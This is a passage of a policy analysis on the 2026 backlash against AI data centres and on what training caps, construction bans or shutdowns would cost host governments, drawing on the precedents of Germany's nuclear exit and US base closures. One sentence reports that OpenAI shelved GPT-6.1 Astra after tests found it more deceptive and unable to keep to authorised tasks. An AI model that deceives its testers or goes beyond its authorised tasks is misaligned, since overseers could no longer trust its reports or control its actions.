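The measures varied widely in strength. Granville, Urbana, Piqua and two other Ohio communities banned data centres outright. Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned those that use more than 25 megawatts. In Illinois, some communities backed a moratorium on large data centres, while others voted on advisory questions, which officials can ignore. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), which tracked the results, also includes votes on rezoning particular sites, on agreements with developers,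 and on whether future projects should need voters' approval.

A limit of 25 megawatts would rule out almost any data centre for training frontier models. It would allow about 13,000 of the GB300 chips planned for Stargate UAE, based on the earlier figure of 510 chips per megawatt, and fewer once the power for cooling is counted. OpenAI's eight buildings in Abilene are designed for 1.2 gigawatts, nearly 50 times the limit. But most of the places that voted are small, and a developer may be able to build in the next township.

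Near-unanimous results also exaggerate how hostile the country is. Opponents of data centres often petitioned for these votes, and they would have concentrated on places where a project had caused anger or where they expected to win. Campaigners in Ohio also wanted a statewide ban on data centres above 25 megawatts. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* reports that they needed more than 413,000 signatures by 1 July, and the ban was not among November's measures. Still, several of the local bans in Ohio passed with around 70 percent of the vote or more, according to Ruddock.

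Some of these restrictions will themselves be hard to reverse. Monterey Park in California banned data centres by public vote in June, with 86 percent in favour, and Governing notes that only another public vote can lift the ban. Ohio towns that amended their charters probably face a similar obstacle. If developers later offered much better terms, a council would have to persuade its voters before accepting them.

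Public votes have done less to undo existing projects. Port Washington, Wisconsin, which already had a large data-centre project, voted about two to one in April to restrict future ones (Katzenberger, 2026, *Wisconsin city passes nation’s first anti-data-center referendum*). The measure requires voter approval before the city creates large new tax-financing districts, which help pay for development. In Independence, Missouri, opponents tried to force a vote on a data centre's tax break, but a judge ruled in March that the law did not allow one. Voters then removed two councillors who had supported the tax break (OPB, 2026, *Data centers are expensive, unpopular*). In Festus, also in Missouri, four councillors lost their seats after backing a $6 billion data centre.

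Those defeats are probably a better warning to politicians than the statewide results. Data centres were not among most voters' top issues in November, according to ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026), but campaigns spent more than $380 million on television advertisements that mentioned them. Data Center Watch, which tracks opposition to the industry, looked at 34 winning candidates for governor and found that 32 supported tighter regulation or restrictions and 12 supported a ban or moratorium.

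The industry also spent heavily. Leading the Future, a political group with money from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started with $140 million, according to Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026). Ruddock says groups like this achieved little with their spending. Companies with a stake in data centres clearly have the means to defend them, which fits the usual account of lock-in, but their spending won them little popularity in November.

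### What the polls measure

Polls suggest that support for local data centres has fallen sharply, though the questions differed. In September 2025, 44 percent of Americans said they would welcome one nearby, according to Fortune (2025). In June 2026, an Echelon Insights survey found that only 27 percent of voters would support building an AI data centre in their community, the lowest support for any project in the survey, including a nuclear power plant. In October, a Bowling Green State University poll found that 71 percent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres.

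The October result is less radical than it sounds, because a temporary ban appeals both to people who want data centres stopped for good and to people who want the state to write better rules before construction resumes. Support for a ban might be much lower in a poll that asked people whether they would accept a data centre that paid all its own electricity costs.

Americans have also become more worried about AI itself. Pew Research Center found that 52 percent were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life, up from 37 percent in 2021. Among adults under 30 the figure was 55 percent, mainly because they feared losing jobs to AI. Many people might therefore welcome slower AI development for economic reasons, even if they have never thought about whether AI could escape human control.

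### Better terms or slower AI?

Most explanations of the votes start with electricity bills. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists energy bills, land use, local control and the economic effects of AI. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) emphasises utility costs and pollution. Clayton Tucker, Texas's new agriculture commissioner, said ranchers everywhere had told him they were worried about water. Few of these accounts mention the danger a very capable AI system might pose.

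Developers could address some of these complaints without building less. They can pay for power lines, use cooling systems that recirculate water, and move noisy equipment away from houses. A resident who objects mainly to higher bills might then accept the project. These measures would not satisfy someone who wants to preserve farmland, and no local agreement can reassure a person who expects AI to take their job.

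Brookings argues that data centres have become a proxy for AI as a whole because they are the most visible part of an industry that people otherwise have little power over. The Echelon poll gives this some support. More voters would accept a nuclear plant than a data centre, even though a nuclear plant is also large and frightens many people. But a nuclear plant produces electricity and a data centre uses it, so the result could instead reflect worries about electricity bills.

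Politicians' actions after winning may be a better guide to the opposition than polls are. David Crowley, Wisconsin's governor-elect, first opposed a moratorium, then supported one under pressure from his Republican opponent. Two days after the election he was discussing rules on disclosure, community support and energy costs, which would set better terms for data centres rather than slow them down. Several of the other winners wanted a moratorium only until their states had passed regulations.

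In Washington state, a coalition of over 100 organisations said Ferguson's proposals fell "far short" of its demands and called for a moratorium. One of its supporters, the president of Washington AI Resistance, wanted development to stop long enough to consider the costs to communities. These groups might back a national limit on new data centres, but they would have less reason to care about a cap on AI training that left every existing data centre running beside their homes.

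The opposition could make a slowdown easier even if few of its members want one for safety reasons. A governor who limits data centres because of AI risk can now expect support from people worried about water. The alliance might break up if the two aims conflicted, for example if regulators allowed a well-designed data centre that would train a much more dangerous model. Safety advocates would then need to persuade voters whose own concerns had already been met.

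### OpenAI's community compacts

OpenAI tried to meet some of these demands two days after the election. It promised to publish a "local compact" for each data centre, with terms to suit the community, according to *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations* (Deutscher, 2026). It repeated a January promise to pay in full for its data centres' electricity and grid upgrades, and said it would cut their power use when the grid was under strain. It also promised to stop asking local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements, though it would still protect trade secrets and security information. It said it would publish its plans, noise projections and the number of jobs it expected to create before building.

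None of this limits how much computing OpenAI can build. The company also asked legislators to make some of the commitments compulsory. That would cost it little extra if it meant to keep them anyway, and would prevent rivals from undercutting it. Google and Anthropic have already made similar promises about electricity costs. Such rules could make scaling politically easier if they satisfied enough voters.

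OpenAI said it would give "financial assurances" to protect other electricity customers if it cancelled or delayed a project, which could make it easier for a state to stop one. Without them, a utility might build a power line for a data centre that never opens and charge households for it, so the state would have a strong reason to keep the project going. If OpenAI has already guaranteed the money, the state can stop the project without leaving its residents to pay, provided the guarantee still applies when the government causes the cancellation.

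Community grants are more likely to create lock-in. Meta has announced a $1 billion fund for teachers, police and fire departments in places where it owns or plans data centres. A fire chief who has bought an engine with Meta's money and hopes for another would be an effective advocate for the company's data centre at a council meeting.

### Can developers build somewhere else?

Data Center Watch found that local opposition blocked or delayed 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, about as many projects as in all of 2025. At the $30 billion per gigawatt reported for Stargate UAE, $130 billion would pay for more than 4 gigawatts. The capacity could be three times as large if the developers counted only buildings and power equipment, since chips and other computing equipment make up most of the cost. Developers may still build some of these projects, either after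 a delay or in another county.

Developers can move a short distance most easily. When King George County in Virginia turned against Amazon, the company went ahead with campuses in four nearby counties. A ban in Granville or Urbana could also lead developers to build nearby. Moving to another state takes longer, because the developer has to find new land and join another queue for electricity, but 38 states still have some kind of sales-tax exemption to attract it. On the day OpenAI announced its compacts, Google announced a $17 billion data centre in Wyoming. Nothing suggests that Google had been driven out of another state, but Wyoming still wanted data centres when other states were having doubts.

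Cutting tax breaks probably won't move many projects by itself, because an estimated 70 percent of Georgia's data-centre construction would have happened without a tax break. The developer of the campus near Brass's home chose the site mainly because it was close to existing power infrastructure. Lydia Mihalik, whose job as Ohio's development director is to attract companies, said of the state's tax break, "I don't think it's as much of a deciding factor going forward."

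Limits on construction are harder to avoid if many states adopt them together. Governors who have called for pauses will soon run Texas and Georgia, two of the largest markets. If both stopped approving new projects, developers would compete for the power available elsewhere, prices would rise, and residents of the remaining states might turn against data centres too. The industry would still grow, because developers could still build the many projects already approved. A national moratorium, like the one Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez proposed, would prevent developers from avoiding limits by moving to another state.

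Developers would probably try other American states first. Some projects could move abroad, but they would then need Washington's permission to import chips instead of a state's permission to build, and the UAE had to wait for that permission. The countries most likely to benefit are those that already have the power supply and a licence to import chips.

### Federal land in Ohio

The federal government can also help developers where voters are hostile. In August 2026, less than three months after DeWine's pause, OpenAI agreed to take about 8 gigawatts of capacity at a campus in Pike County, Ohio. OpenAI (2026) describes the site as a mix of private land and land that the US Department of Energy controls at a former uranium enrichment plant. According to CBS News' *Trump officials announce data center and gas plants*, the plant was one of 16 federal sites where the department had said it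 could invite technology companies to build.

The campus would use 320 times as much power as the towns with 25-megawatt limits allow. At 510 chips per megawatt, it could hold about 4 million GB300s, although OpenAI will probably install newer chips. This one project could therefore offset many local bans. OpenAI's decision also suggests the pause on exemptions did not deter the company, unless the developer had already secured a tax break.

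SB Energy, a SoftBank company, will build and own the data centre and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. The first 800 megawatts should be ready in 2028 and the rest by 2032. OpenAI expects 35,000 construction jobs and 2,500 permanent ones, and has promised a $40 million community fund to match one from SB Energy. Together, the two funds equal about 0.03 percent of the campus's cost, if it costs as much per gigawatt as Stargate UAE. OpenAI also plans an "Ohio Community Compact" and will give the state's college students up to $84 million in credits for its coding tool.

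Ohio's politicians have welcomed the campus. State Senator Shane Wilkin called it the most significant economic development in southern Ohio's modern history, in a statement published by SB Energy. People in Pike County may well see it differently from people in Granville, because their site is a contaminated uranium plant that closed, not farmland they want to protect. A county that gets the jobs can strongly support a data centre even when there is opposition across the state.

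Although the project is on federal land, it is still subject to state government. Its later stages need new gas power plants and transmission lines, and OpenAI says that development depends on permits, environmental reviews and financing. Texas paused environmental permits in September, and Ohio's incoming Democratic governor could try something similar. OpenAI will pay only for capacity that SB Energy has finished, so a long delay would at first cost SB Energy more than OpenAI. Nvidia could also lose money, because it is investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy and providing credit support for the first 4.25 gigawatts.

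A dispute over those permits would set the state against a federal government that has promoted the site as a way to keep America ahead in AI. The Trump administration would probably side with the developer. But a later administration that wanted to slow AI would already control part of the land.

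## What different kinds of slowdown would cost host governments

While American states and towns were restricting data centres in 2026, the federal government and OpenAI held back several finished AI models. Holding back these models did not close any data centres or stop any construction. A government that wanted a longer slowdown could cap the training of new models, ban new data centres or shut down existing ones. A host government would lose something different in each case.

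### Models held back in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new Mythos model had powerful hacking abilities. On 2 June President Trump issued an executive order that led to a "voluntary framework" for the most capable models and explicitly ruled out a licensing requirement. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department told Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

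The controls lasted less than three weeks. Anthropic had restored worldwide access to Fable 5 by 1 July, according to Fortune (2026). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said officials had spent the time making sure the model was in "alignment" with US interests.

On 26 June, OpenAI also limited a release at the government's request, offering GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman called this "bad news". The government cleared a broad launch by 8 July. In September OpenAI held back a model on its own initiative. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which fell slightly short on safety. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had been more deceptive in tests and had trouble keeping to authorised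 tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, sees the government's actions as a licensing system that is voluntary in name only. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he accepts that restricting Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects to the secrecy and to a president deciding alone which companies may release their models. The administration reportedly finished its framework in August but has not published it, so foreign governments cannot check how it applies to them. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) says it is unknown whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

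At least one partner country noticed the delays, which Liam Byrne raised at the British parliamentary hearing in July. But the extra chips Narayan wanted for Britain would not have helped in June, because the order restricted who could use the models, wherever the servers were. A host could have lost access to Fable 5 overnight, even if the model was running in a data centre in that country.

### Why a few weeks' delay proves little

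These episodes show that the US government can withhold a model within days, without a vote in Congress, and that developers will comply. OpenAI had about a dozen partner governments by June, but it still limited GPT-5.6. This gives little support to Leicht's theory that foreign partners could protect a developer in Washington, although the 12-day delay gave those partners little time or reason to organise.

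The delays in access to new models are a poor guide to what would happen if governments halted construction or training. Builders kept working, data centres kept running older models, and developers could go on training new ones. Customers had good reason to expect the missing models soon. Waiting three weeks for a better model is a minor inconvenience, but a three-year halt to a construction project would force its electricians to find other jobs.

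The Anthropic case was more disruptive than the others because customers were already using the models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* points out that withdrawing a model after release creates uncertainty for customers everywhere. A ministry that had built a service on Fable 5 would have had to switch to another model or suspend the service. If models were withdrawn often, foreign governments might buy elsewhere. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that limits on releases and exports could help Chinese developers sell competing models abroad. The main effect would then be a change of supplier, much as Microsoft replaced OpenAI in Narvik.

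### The bill to stop data-centre construction

The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, would reach much further. It would bar companies from starting to build or upgrade AI data centres and from continuing work already under way. The bill covers any site that develops or runs AI models at scale. It also covers sites above 20 megawatts that have liquid cooling or can supply at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers, even if they are not used for AI. A rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips draws about seven times the 20-kilowatt threshold.

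Existing data centres could keep running. But the bill doesn't define "upgrading", and a regulator might decide that replacing old servers with faster ones counts. If so, those data centres would gradually become less useful, and Abilene's tax revenue would shrink much as it would under a cap on new chips.

The moratorium has no end date and would last until Congress passed laws that required federal approval of AI products before release, prevented AI from displacing workers and shared the industry's wealth with the public. The laws would also have to prevent new or upgraded data centres from raising electricity bills or harming the environment, give nearby communities the power to reject them, and expressly end the moratorium. Congress could easily take years to agree on all this, so a host would be wise to treat the ban as indefinite.

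Another condition bars governments from subsidising the construction, upgrading or operation of these later data centres. That would end sales-tax exemptions like those in Virginia and Texas for any site built or upgraded after the moratorium. States would lose their main way of competing for data centres, but so would their rivals, and state treasuries would probably gain. Cities would lose some of the construction they had hoped for, though they could fully tax whatever companies did build.

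Foreign hosts would face a ban on American chips unless they had laws comparable to those Congress had yet to write. Probably no country has laws covering everything on the list, so at first the ban would apply almost everywhere. It would also cover re-exports and transfers within a country, which could stop the owner of a failed data centre from selling its chips to a neighbour. To qualify, a host would presumably have to stop subsidising data centres. That would be awkward for the UAE, where state-backed companies are building the Abu Dhabi campus.

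The bill may have a loophole. A foreign country that passed comparable laws before the United States did could import American chips while construction in America was still frozen. Developers would then have a strong reason to build there, so the moratorium could increase the number of data centres in that country.

The bill's sponsors call it "a reasonable pause to the development of AI" in the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. But developers could still train new models in their existing data centres, and might use a larger share of those for training if they couldn't build more. Hosts could therefore lose thousands of construction jobs while developers continued some of the work that most worries the sponsors. A fixed stock of computers would still limit how far developers could scale.

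The bill is unlikely to advance in either chamber, according to *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), an Associated Press report published by PBS. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on 24 June. Her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) lists nine cosponsors, none of whom represents Virginia or Texas. That is what one would expect if data centres created political lock-in, but nine people are too few to show much.

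### What the draft treaty would take from a host

The MIRI treaty, proposed by Scher and colleagues, would limit training directly and let hosts keep their data centres. Governments would have 120 days to register every cluster of more than 16 H100 chips. Large data centres could stay where they are, remain privately owned and keep running existing models. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

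Inspectors would have to check that nobody was using the chips for forbidden training. They could do this with cameras, measurements of power use, or software and hardware on the chips. They could also slow the connections between chips. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does, so the data centre could still run models for users but would struggle to train a large one.

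For many hosts, the most serious harm would be a loss of control. Any training run above 10^22 operations would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Sixteen H100s could reach that threshold in about a week, so a government training even a modest model in its own language might need permission from both countries. A government that had bought sovereign compute to escape American control would have to admit Chinese inspectors as well as American ones.

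The treaty's technical body could also order a country to move its chips into fewer places. This would conflict with the UAE's reported plan to spread out its data centres to protect them from missiles. Scher and colleagues allow less intrusive inspections at sensitive sites, which might help protect military data, but other members could see these exceptions as unfair.

Two provisions could make the treaty much more expensive for hosts than a simple cap on training. If inspectors could not verify what a data centre was doing, its operator would have to switch the chips off. The treaty's council, initially just the United States and China, could also limit world production of AI chips to replacing old ones and "modest expansion". Scher and colleagues don't say how much growth would count as modest. If it meant 10 percent a year, a campus with 200 megawatts running that grew at the same rate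 would take about 17 years to reach 1 gigawatt.

If a country that refused to join tried to build superintelligence, others might go beyond sanctions and, as a last resort, use military force. A member could leave with a year's notice, but it would first have to hand over its large clusters and chip-making equipment or make them unusable.

Before joining the treaty, a government with many recent chips is in a good position to hold out. Once it has joined, it would lose those chips by leaving, so it has more reason to stay than a member with nothing to surrender. The threat of losing chips works only if the other members can enforce it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

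Some hosts might gain business. Scher and colleagues mention an option, outside their draft, for major powers to put important AI infrastructure in third countries. The host could confiscate or destroy the infrastructure if its owner left the treaty. A small country that both Washington and Beijing trusted might be paid well for this, but it would have to agree to seize a superpower's property in a crisis.

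### An illustration: one campus under four slowdowns

The differences are easier to see with numbers. Suppose a company plans a 1-gigawatt campus and has 200 megawatts running. It expects to open another 200 megawatts at the end of each of the next four years. The campus is imaginary, and the following assumptions, which borrow roughly from real projects, are only meant to show relative costs:

- Building work employs 5,000 people until the campus is finished. Stargate UAE had slightly more than that on site in December 2025.
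- The full campus has 500 permanent workers. This lies between Abilene's guaranteed minimum and Oracle's forecast for the site, after adjusting for size.
- The full campus pays $35 million a year in local taxes, in line with the Abilene development corporation's estimate for the city and county together.
- Permanent jobs and taxes rise in proportion to capacity, and the operator replaces servers as they age.

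With no slowdown, annual tax revenue rises from $7 million in the first year to $35 million in the fifth, for a total of $105 million over the five years. Construction employs 5,000 people for four years, or 20,000 worker-years.

| Slowdown | Construction, worker-years | Permanent jobs in year five | Local tax over five years | Local access to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release delayed by weeks | 20,000 | 500 | $105 million | Newest model arrives late |
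| Cap on training | 0 to 20,000 | 100 to 500 | $35–105 million | Existing models continue |
| Ban on construction | 0 | 100 | $35 million | New models continue, but capacity is limited |
| Full shutdown | 0 | About 0 | About 0 | Campus supplies none |

The construction ban costs the host $70 million in tax and ends all of the building work. A full shutdown costs another $35 million in tax and eliminates the last 100 jobs. Most of the jobs and tax lost in a shutdown are therefore lost by stopping construction, because so little of the campus is running. The shutdown would be much worse than the ban for hospitals, schools or ministries that relied on the campus, unless they could get the same service elsewhere.

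The order changes once the campus is complete. A ban on new data centres would then take away nothing the host already had, and could make its site more valuable by limiting competition. In a shutdown, the host would lose $35 million a year and 500 jobs. A government with a finished campus might therefore support a construction ban that it would have opposed a few years earlier, while a government with a half-built campus might still oppose it.

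The host's loss under a cap on training varies widely because it depends on whether anyone still wants the remaining 800 megawatts. If people and businesses want to run existing models on all of it, the host loses nothing listed in the table. If the developer cancels all of it, the host loses as much as it would under a construction ban. If the developer builds half of it, the host gets 10,000 worker-years of construction, 300 permanent jobs and $84 million in tax. The tax falls by only a fifth because the cancelled buildings would have opened last and been taxed for the fewest years.

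A host government gets most of its benefits from data centres being built and run. It usually makes little difference to the local treasury whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one. A cap on training that let people keep using existing models could therefore cost a host far less than a ban on building data centres, even if the cap did more to slow the development of dangerous AI.

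These figures leave out some important costs. The missing 800 megawatts would cost about $24 billion at the price reported for Stargate UAE. Much of that would go to chip suppliers abroad, but a host that had invested its own money could lose far more than it would have collected in tax. Someone would also have to pay for power stations and transmission lines that the campus no longer needed. *How AI Data Centers Are Shaping Politics* (Tran, 2026) reports that the largest American AI companies have promised the White House to sign long-term energy contracts so that households don't pay if a project falls short of expectations. The promise isn't binding and may not have been meant to cover a government-imposed slowdown.

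The example probably doesn't understate the ordinary local benefits by much, because, as Tran notes, tax breaks often cancel out some or all of the revenue. A host with more generous tax breaks than Abilene's would have less tax revenue to lose.

### Would developers keep building under a training cap?

The strongest reason to doubt that a training cap would cost host governments little is that investors are paying for the progress they expect as well as for today's demand. Barnett, who helped to write the draft treaty, makes a similar point about the current build-out. A lender might finance the last 800 megawatts because it expects models in 2029 to do work that today's models can't. If a treaty ruled out those models, the lender could withdraw, and the host would lose the construction jobs even without a ban on construction.

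The effects could spread well beyond the host. According to Tran, AI-related investment accounted for about 40 percent of US economic growth in 2025, and the largest technology companies were on course to spend as much as $650 billion on infrastructure and equipment in 2026. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, acknowledged that a slowdown in this investment could cause a recession. The US government would have to consider that risk with any policy that frightened investors, even one that didn't mention data centres.

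But a training cap would also remove some of the industry's costs and protect some of its revenue. Developers would no longer have to pay for ever larger training runs. Their best models would stay valuable for longer, because new competitors could not legally train better ones. The treaty would restrict research into more efficient AI chips too, so serving more users would take more chips and buildings than it otherwise would.

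Demand for existing models could also keep growing for years, as customers learned to use more of the models' abilities and gave AI agents longer tasks. A hypothetical campus in Norway might find it easier to sell its computing capacity than one in a remote part of Texas that a developer had chosen for training, because it could serve European customers like those Microsoft wants to supply from Narvik.

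A training cap would probably cancel some planned data centres but leave most running ones in use. The first year or two would probably be the worst, when investors did not yet know how much demand remained. Developers that had borrowed because they expected rapid growth could fail even if their models were still profitable to run. As Leicht pointed out about a financial crash, other companies could take over the data centres, perhaps at a much lower price. The host would keep its permanent jobs, and it would keep most of its tax revenue unless it taxed the chips at their market value and that value collapsed.

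If this is right, hosts would resist a training cap less than a construction ban. The hosts with the most to lose from a cap would be those with large plans and little built, and they have few workers or tax receipts to defend. The British government's response to OpenAI's pause suggests that a host can tolerate losing a project at that stage. A host with a busy campus has more people who would defend it, but the host would also keep more jobs and tax receipts under a cap. The hardest cases would be places in the middle of a building boom, where thousands of construction workers expect several more years of work, and governments that wanted a data centre in order to have the most advanced AI.

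This argument applies only partly to the treaty, which might limit chip production. A host with 200 megawatts running and 800 planned could find plenty of customers and still be unable to buy the chips for its expansion. Negotiators could reduce opposition from hosts by allowing more chips for running existing models, but with a larger stock, a country that broke the agreement could resume forbidden training sooner. The treaty would then have to rely more on inspections.

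A cap may also cost hosts more the longer governments wait to impose it. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence just by running. They warn that if developers train models that are dangerous to use, governments will have to control use as well as training. The US government has already withdrawn two finished models for almost three weeks on national security grounds. If such restrictions became permanent, data centres would lose some of the work that a cap on training alone would leave them. A host that mainly wants to keep its data centre busy therefore has a reason to prefer a cap on training now to a broader one later.

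## Two precedents: Germany's nuclear exit and US military base closures

Estimates of what a shutdown would cost a host are partly guesswork, because no government seems to have closed a working data centre to slow AI. But governments have ended other things they once promoted. Germany shut down its nuclear power stations, and the United States closed or shrank hundreds of military bases. The main obstacle in Germany was legal claims by the power companies, while in the United States it was members of Congress defending local jobs. A government that wanted to close data centres could face both.

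### Germany changes its mind twice

In 2001 the German government and the electricity companies agreed to phase out nuclear power. Each plant received an allowance, a fixed amount of electricity it could still generate before it had to close. The agreement set no final date, and a company could transfer an old plant's allowance to a newer one. In December 2010 a later government increased the allowances by enough to run each plant for another 12 years on average. Three months later, a tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima plant in Japan. That summer the German parliament cancelled the extra allowances and set a closing date for every plant, the last at the end of 2022.

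The companies complained to Germany's Federal Constitutional Court that parliament had violated their property rights. The court upheld most of the law in December 2016. In *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016), it ruled that the closures were not expropriation, because the state had limited how the owners could use their plants but had not acquired the plants for itself or anyone else. On this reasoning, a government that shuts a data centre may owe less compensation than one that seizes it, as some host governments did with mines in Vernon's obsolescing bargain.

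The court also let parliament cancel the 2010 allowances, because the companies had given nothing in return for them and had had only a few months to adapt to them. Fukushima revealed no new danger in German reactors, but the court held that legislators dealing with a high-risk technology may give weight to an event that changes only public awareness of the risks. A German government that restricted AI after an accident abroad could cite that passage, although it would first have to persuade the court that AI was a comparable risk.

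The court faulted the law on two narrower points. First, Vattenfall, which the Swedish state owns, and the German company RWE could not use up their original allowances before their plants had to close. Those allowances deserved more protection because they had compensated the companies for the original phase-out. Second, some companies had invested in their plants because of the 2010 extension, and parliament had made that spending worthless within months.

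The promises made to data-centre operators also vary in strength. Virginia's ordinary tax exemption is a little like the 2010 allowances, since most operators have signed agreements that let the legislature change it. Amazon's separately negotiated agreement is closer to the original allowances. American courts would apply different rules, but they too would probably look at what the company gave up in return.

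### How Germany calculated the compensation

Parliament's first attempt to compensate the companies failed. A 2018 law required them to try to sell their unused allowances to competitors before asking the state for money. In *The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act* (2020), the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the law had never taken effect, because it depended on a binding answer from the European Commission and the government had received only an informal one. The court also found that the law would have been inadequate even if it had taken effect, because a company had to accept a buyer's terms without knowing which terms the state would consider fair, or risk getting nothing.

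In March 2021 the government settled with all four companies. It agreed to pay them €33.22 for each megawatt-hour they could no longer generate, according to the environment ministry's summary of the deal, *Wesentliche Ergebnisse der Gespräche mit den EVU*. The government based this price on market conditions at the time.

| Company | For unused allowances | For wasted investment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
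| Vattenfall | €1,425 million | None | €1,425 million |
| RWE | €860 million | €20 million | €880 million |
| EnBW | None | €80 million | €80 million |
| E.ON | None | €42.5 million | €42.5 million |
| All four | €2,285 million | €142.5 million | €2,427.5 million |

RWE had 25.9 million megawatt-hours left over, worth €860 million at the agreed price of €33.22 each. Vattenfall had 35.3 million left over and sold E.ON another 13 million for €13.92 each, which the state topped up to the agreed price. About 94 percent of the compensation paid for electricity that the original compromise had entitled the companies to generate. The remaining €142.5 million covered investments they had made because of the cancelled 12-year extension, but they got nothing for the profits they might have made during it.

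The German government had to refund about €6.3 billion after the Federal Constitutional Court (2017) struck down its tax on nuclear fuel. Compensation for closing the plants came to less than 40 percent of that. States that choose to tax data centres rather than restrict them could also have to refund the revenue if they design the tax badly.

### Vattenfall's claim under a treaty

Vattenfall also took Germany to investor-state arbitration, where an international tribunal, rather than a German court, hears a foreign investor's claim against a government, usually under a treaty. Vattenfall relied on the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investments in energy, according to the case summary *Vattenfall AB and others v. Federal Republic of Germany*. It filed the case in 2012 and claimed €4.7 billion, according to *Vattenfall v. Germany (II)*, a record kept by UNCTAD, the UN's trade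 and development body. While the case was still running, Clean Energy Wire reported in *Costs rise in Vattenfall lawsuit over German government's nuclear phase-out* that Germany had spent at least €21.7 million on lawyers, experts and fees.

The 2021 settlement ended the case before the tribunal decided whether Germany had broken the treaty. Vattenfall got 30 percent of what it claimed. Its chief executive called the deal conservative but acceptable, according to S&P Global. Boué (2021), in *Vattenfall vs. Germany*, argued that Germany had paid far too much. He wrote that investors usually inflate such claims and that Vattenfall could not have expected much more even if it had won.

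But Germany already owed Vattenfall some compensation under the German constitution. RWE could not use the treaty against Germany because it is a German company, yet it got the same price per megawatt-hour. So Vattenfall doesn't seem to have got better terms through the treaty, though its pending treaty case may have raised the price for both companies.

A developer could bring a similar claim over a data centre only if its home country and the host had a suitable treaty in force, which may not be the case. The Energy Charter Treaty would be an unlikely basis, since a data centre uses energy rather than producing it. Investment treaties protect foreign investors, so OpenAI and Amazon could not use one against the United States over sites in Texas or Virginia.

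These treaties also generally protect only investments inside the country the investor is suing. If Washington withheld chips from Stargate UAE, the empty buildings would be in Abu Dhabi, so G42 would have trouble suing the United States even if a treaty existed. The Emirati fund MGX might have a better case over its stakes in American developers, again if a treaty covered them. In Britain, OpenAI had said only that it would explore using some chips, so it would have struggled to show that it had invested anything. Nscale has invested in Narvik, but it is a British company, so its rights would depend on what Britain and Norway had agreed.

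Treaty protection can also weaken after a company has invested. In 2024 two coal investors dropped a €1.4 billion claim against the Netherlands after a German court ruled that EU law did not allow it, according to Law360's *Investors' $1.4B Euro ICSID Claim Ended After German Court Bars Intra-EU Claims* (2024). That ruling concerned claims by EU investors against EU governments, so it would not obviously stop an American or Emirati company from bringing a claim.

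### Why the exit went ahead anyway

The legal fight lasted a decade but did not stop the closures. The constitutional court left the closing dates in force while parliament worked out what to pay. RWE said the 2016 ruling would not affect the exit, according to Clean Energy Wire (2016). The settlement contract, the Bundestag's *Öffentlich-rechtlicher Vertrag über die Zahlung eines finanziellen Ausgleichs aufgrund des beschleunigten Atomausstiegs* (2021), kept the 2022 deadline, and the companies agreed to drop their lawsuits and give up further claims.

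By then the companies were mainly arguing about money. In 2001 they had accepted that nuclear power would end, and the 2011 law gave them up to 11 years to prepare. An AI developer that had never agreed to any limit and had only months to comply would probably fight much harder.

Germany kept its last three reactors running until April 2023, a few months past its deadline, because Russia's invasion of Ukraine had caused an energy crisis. A government might delay closing data centres for similar reasons if hospitals and ministries depended on them. The delay made little difference to a nuclear exit that had taken two decades, but a similar one could matter a lot if developers were close to training a dangerous model.

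### How Congress protected military bases

The US government owned its military bases, so it did not have to compensate a company for closing them, but closing them became politically difficult. Until the 1970s, presidents could close bases more or less as they liked. After a wave of closures, Congress passed a law in 1977 that required long studies before the military could close a large base, and opponents could challenge the studies in court. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Base Closure and Realignment (BRAC)*, the law effectively halted closures of bases of any significant size, although it did not forbid them.

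The law covered only bases in the United States and its territories. People who live near American bases abroad do not elect anyone to Congress. Foreign hosts of data centres are in much the same position, which suggests that it would be easier for the US government to withhold chips from Abu Dhabi than to stop construction in Texas. The UAE's investments in American jobs may partly make up for its lack of votes.

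### A list that Congress had to take or leave

In 1988 Congress created the Base Realignment and Closure process, or BRAC, to get round the deadlock. The defence secretary proposes a list of bases to close or "realign", which usually means moving some of their work elsewhere. An independent commission holds public hearings, visits bases and can change the list. The president then accepts the list or sends it back. If he accepts it, the closures go ahead unless Congress rejects the entire list within 45 days.

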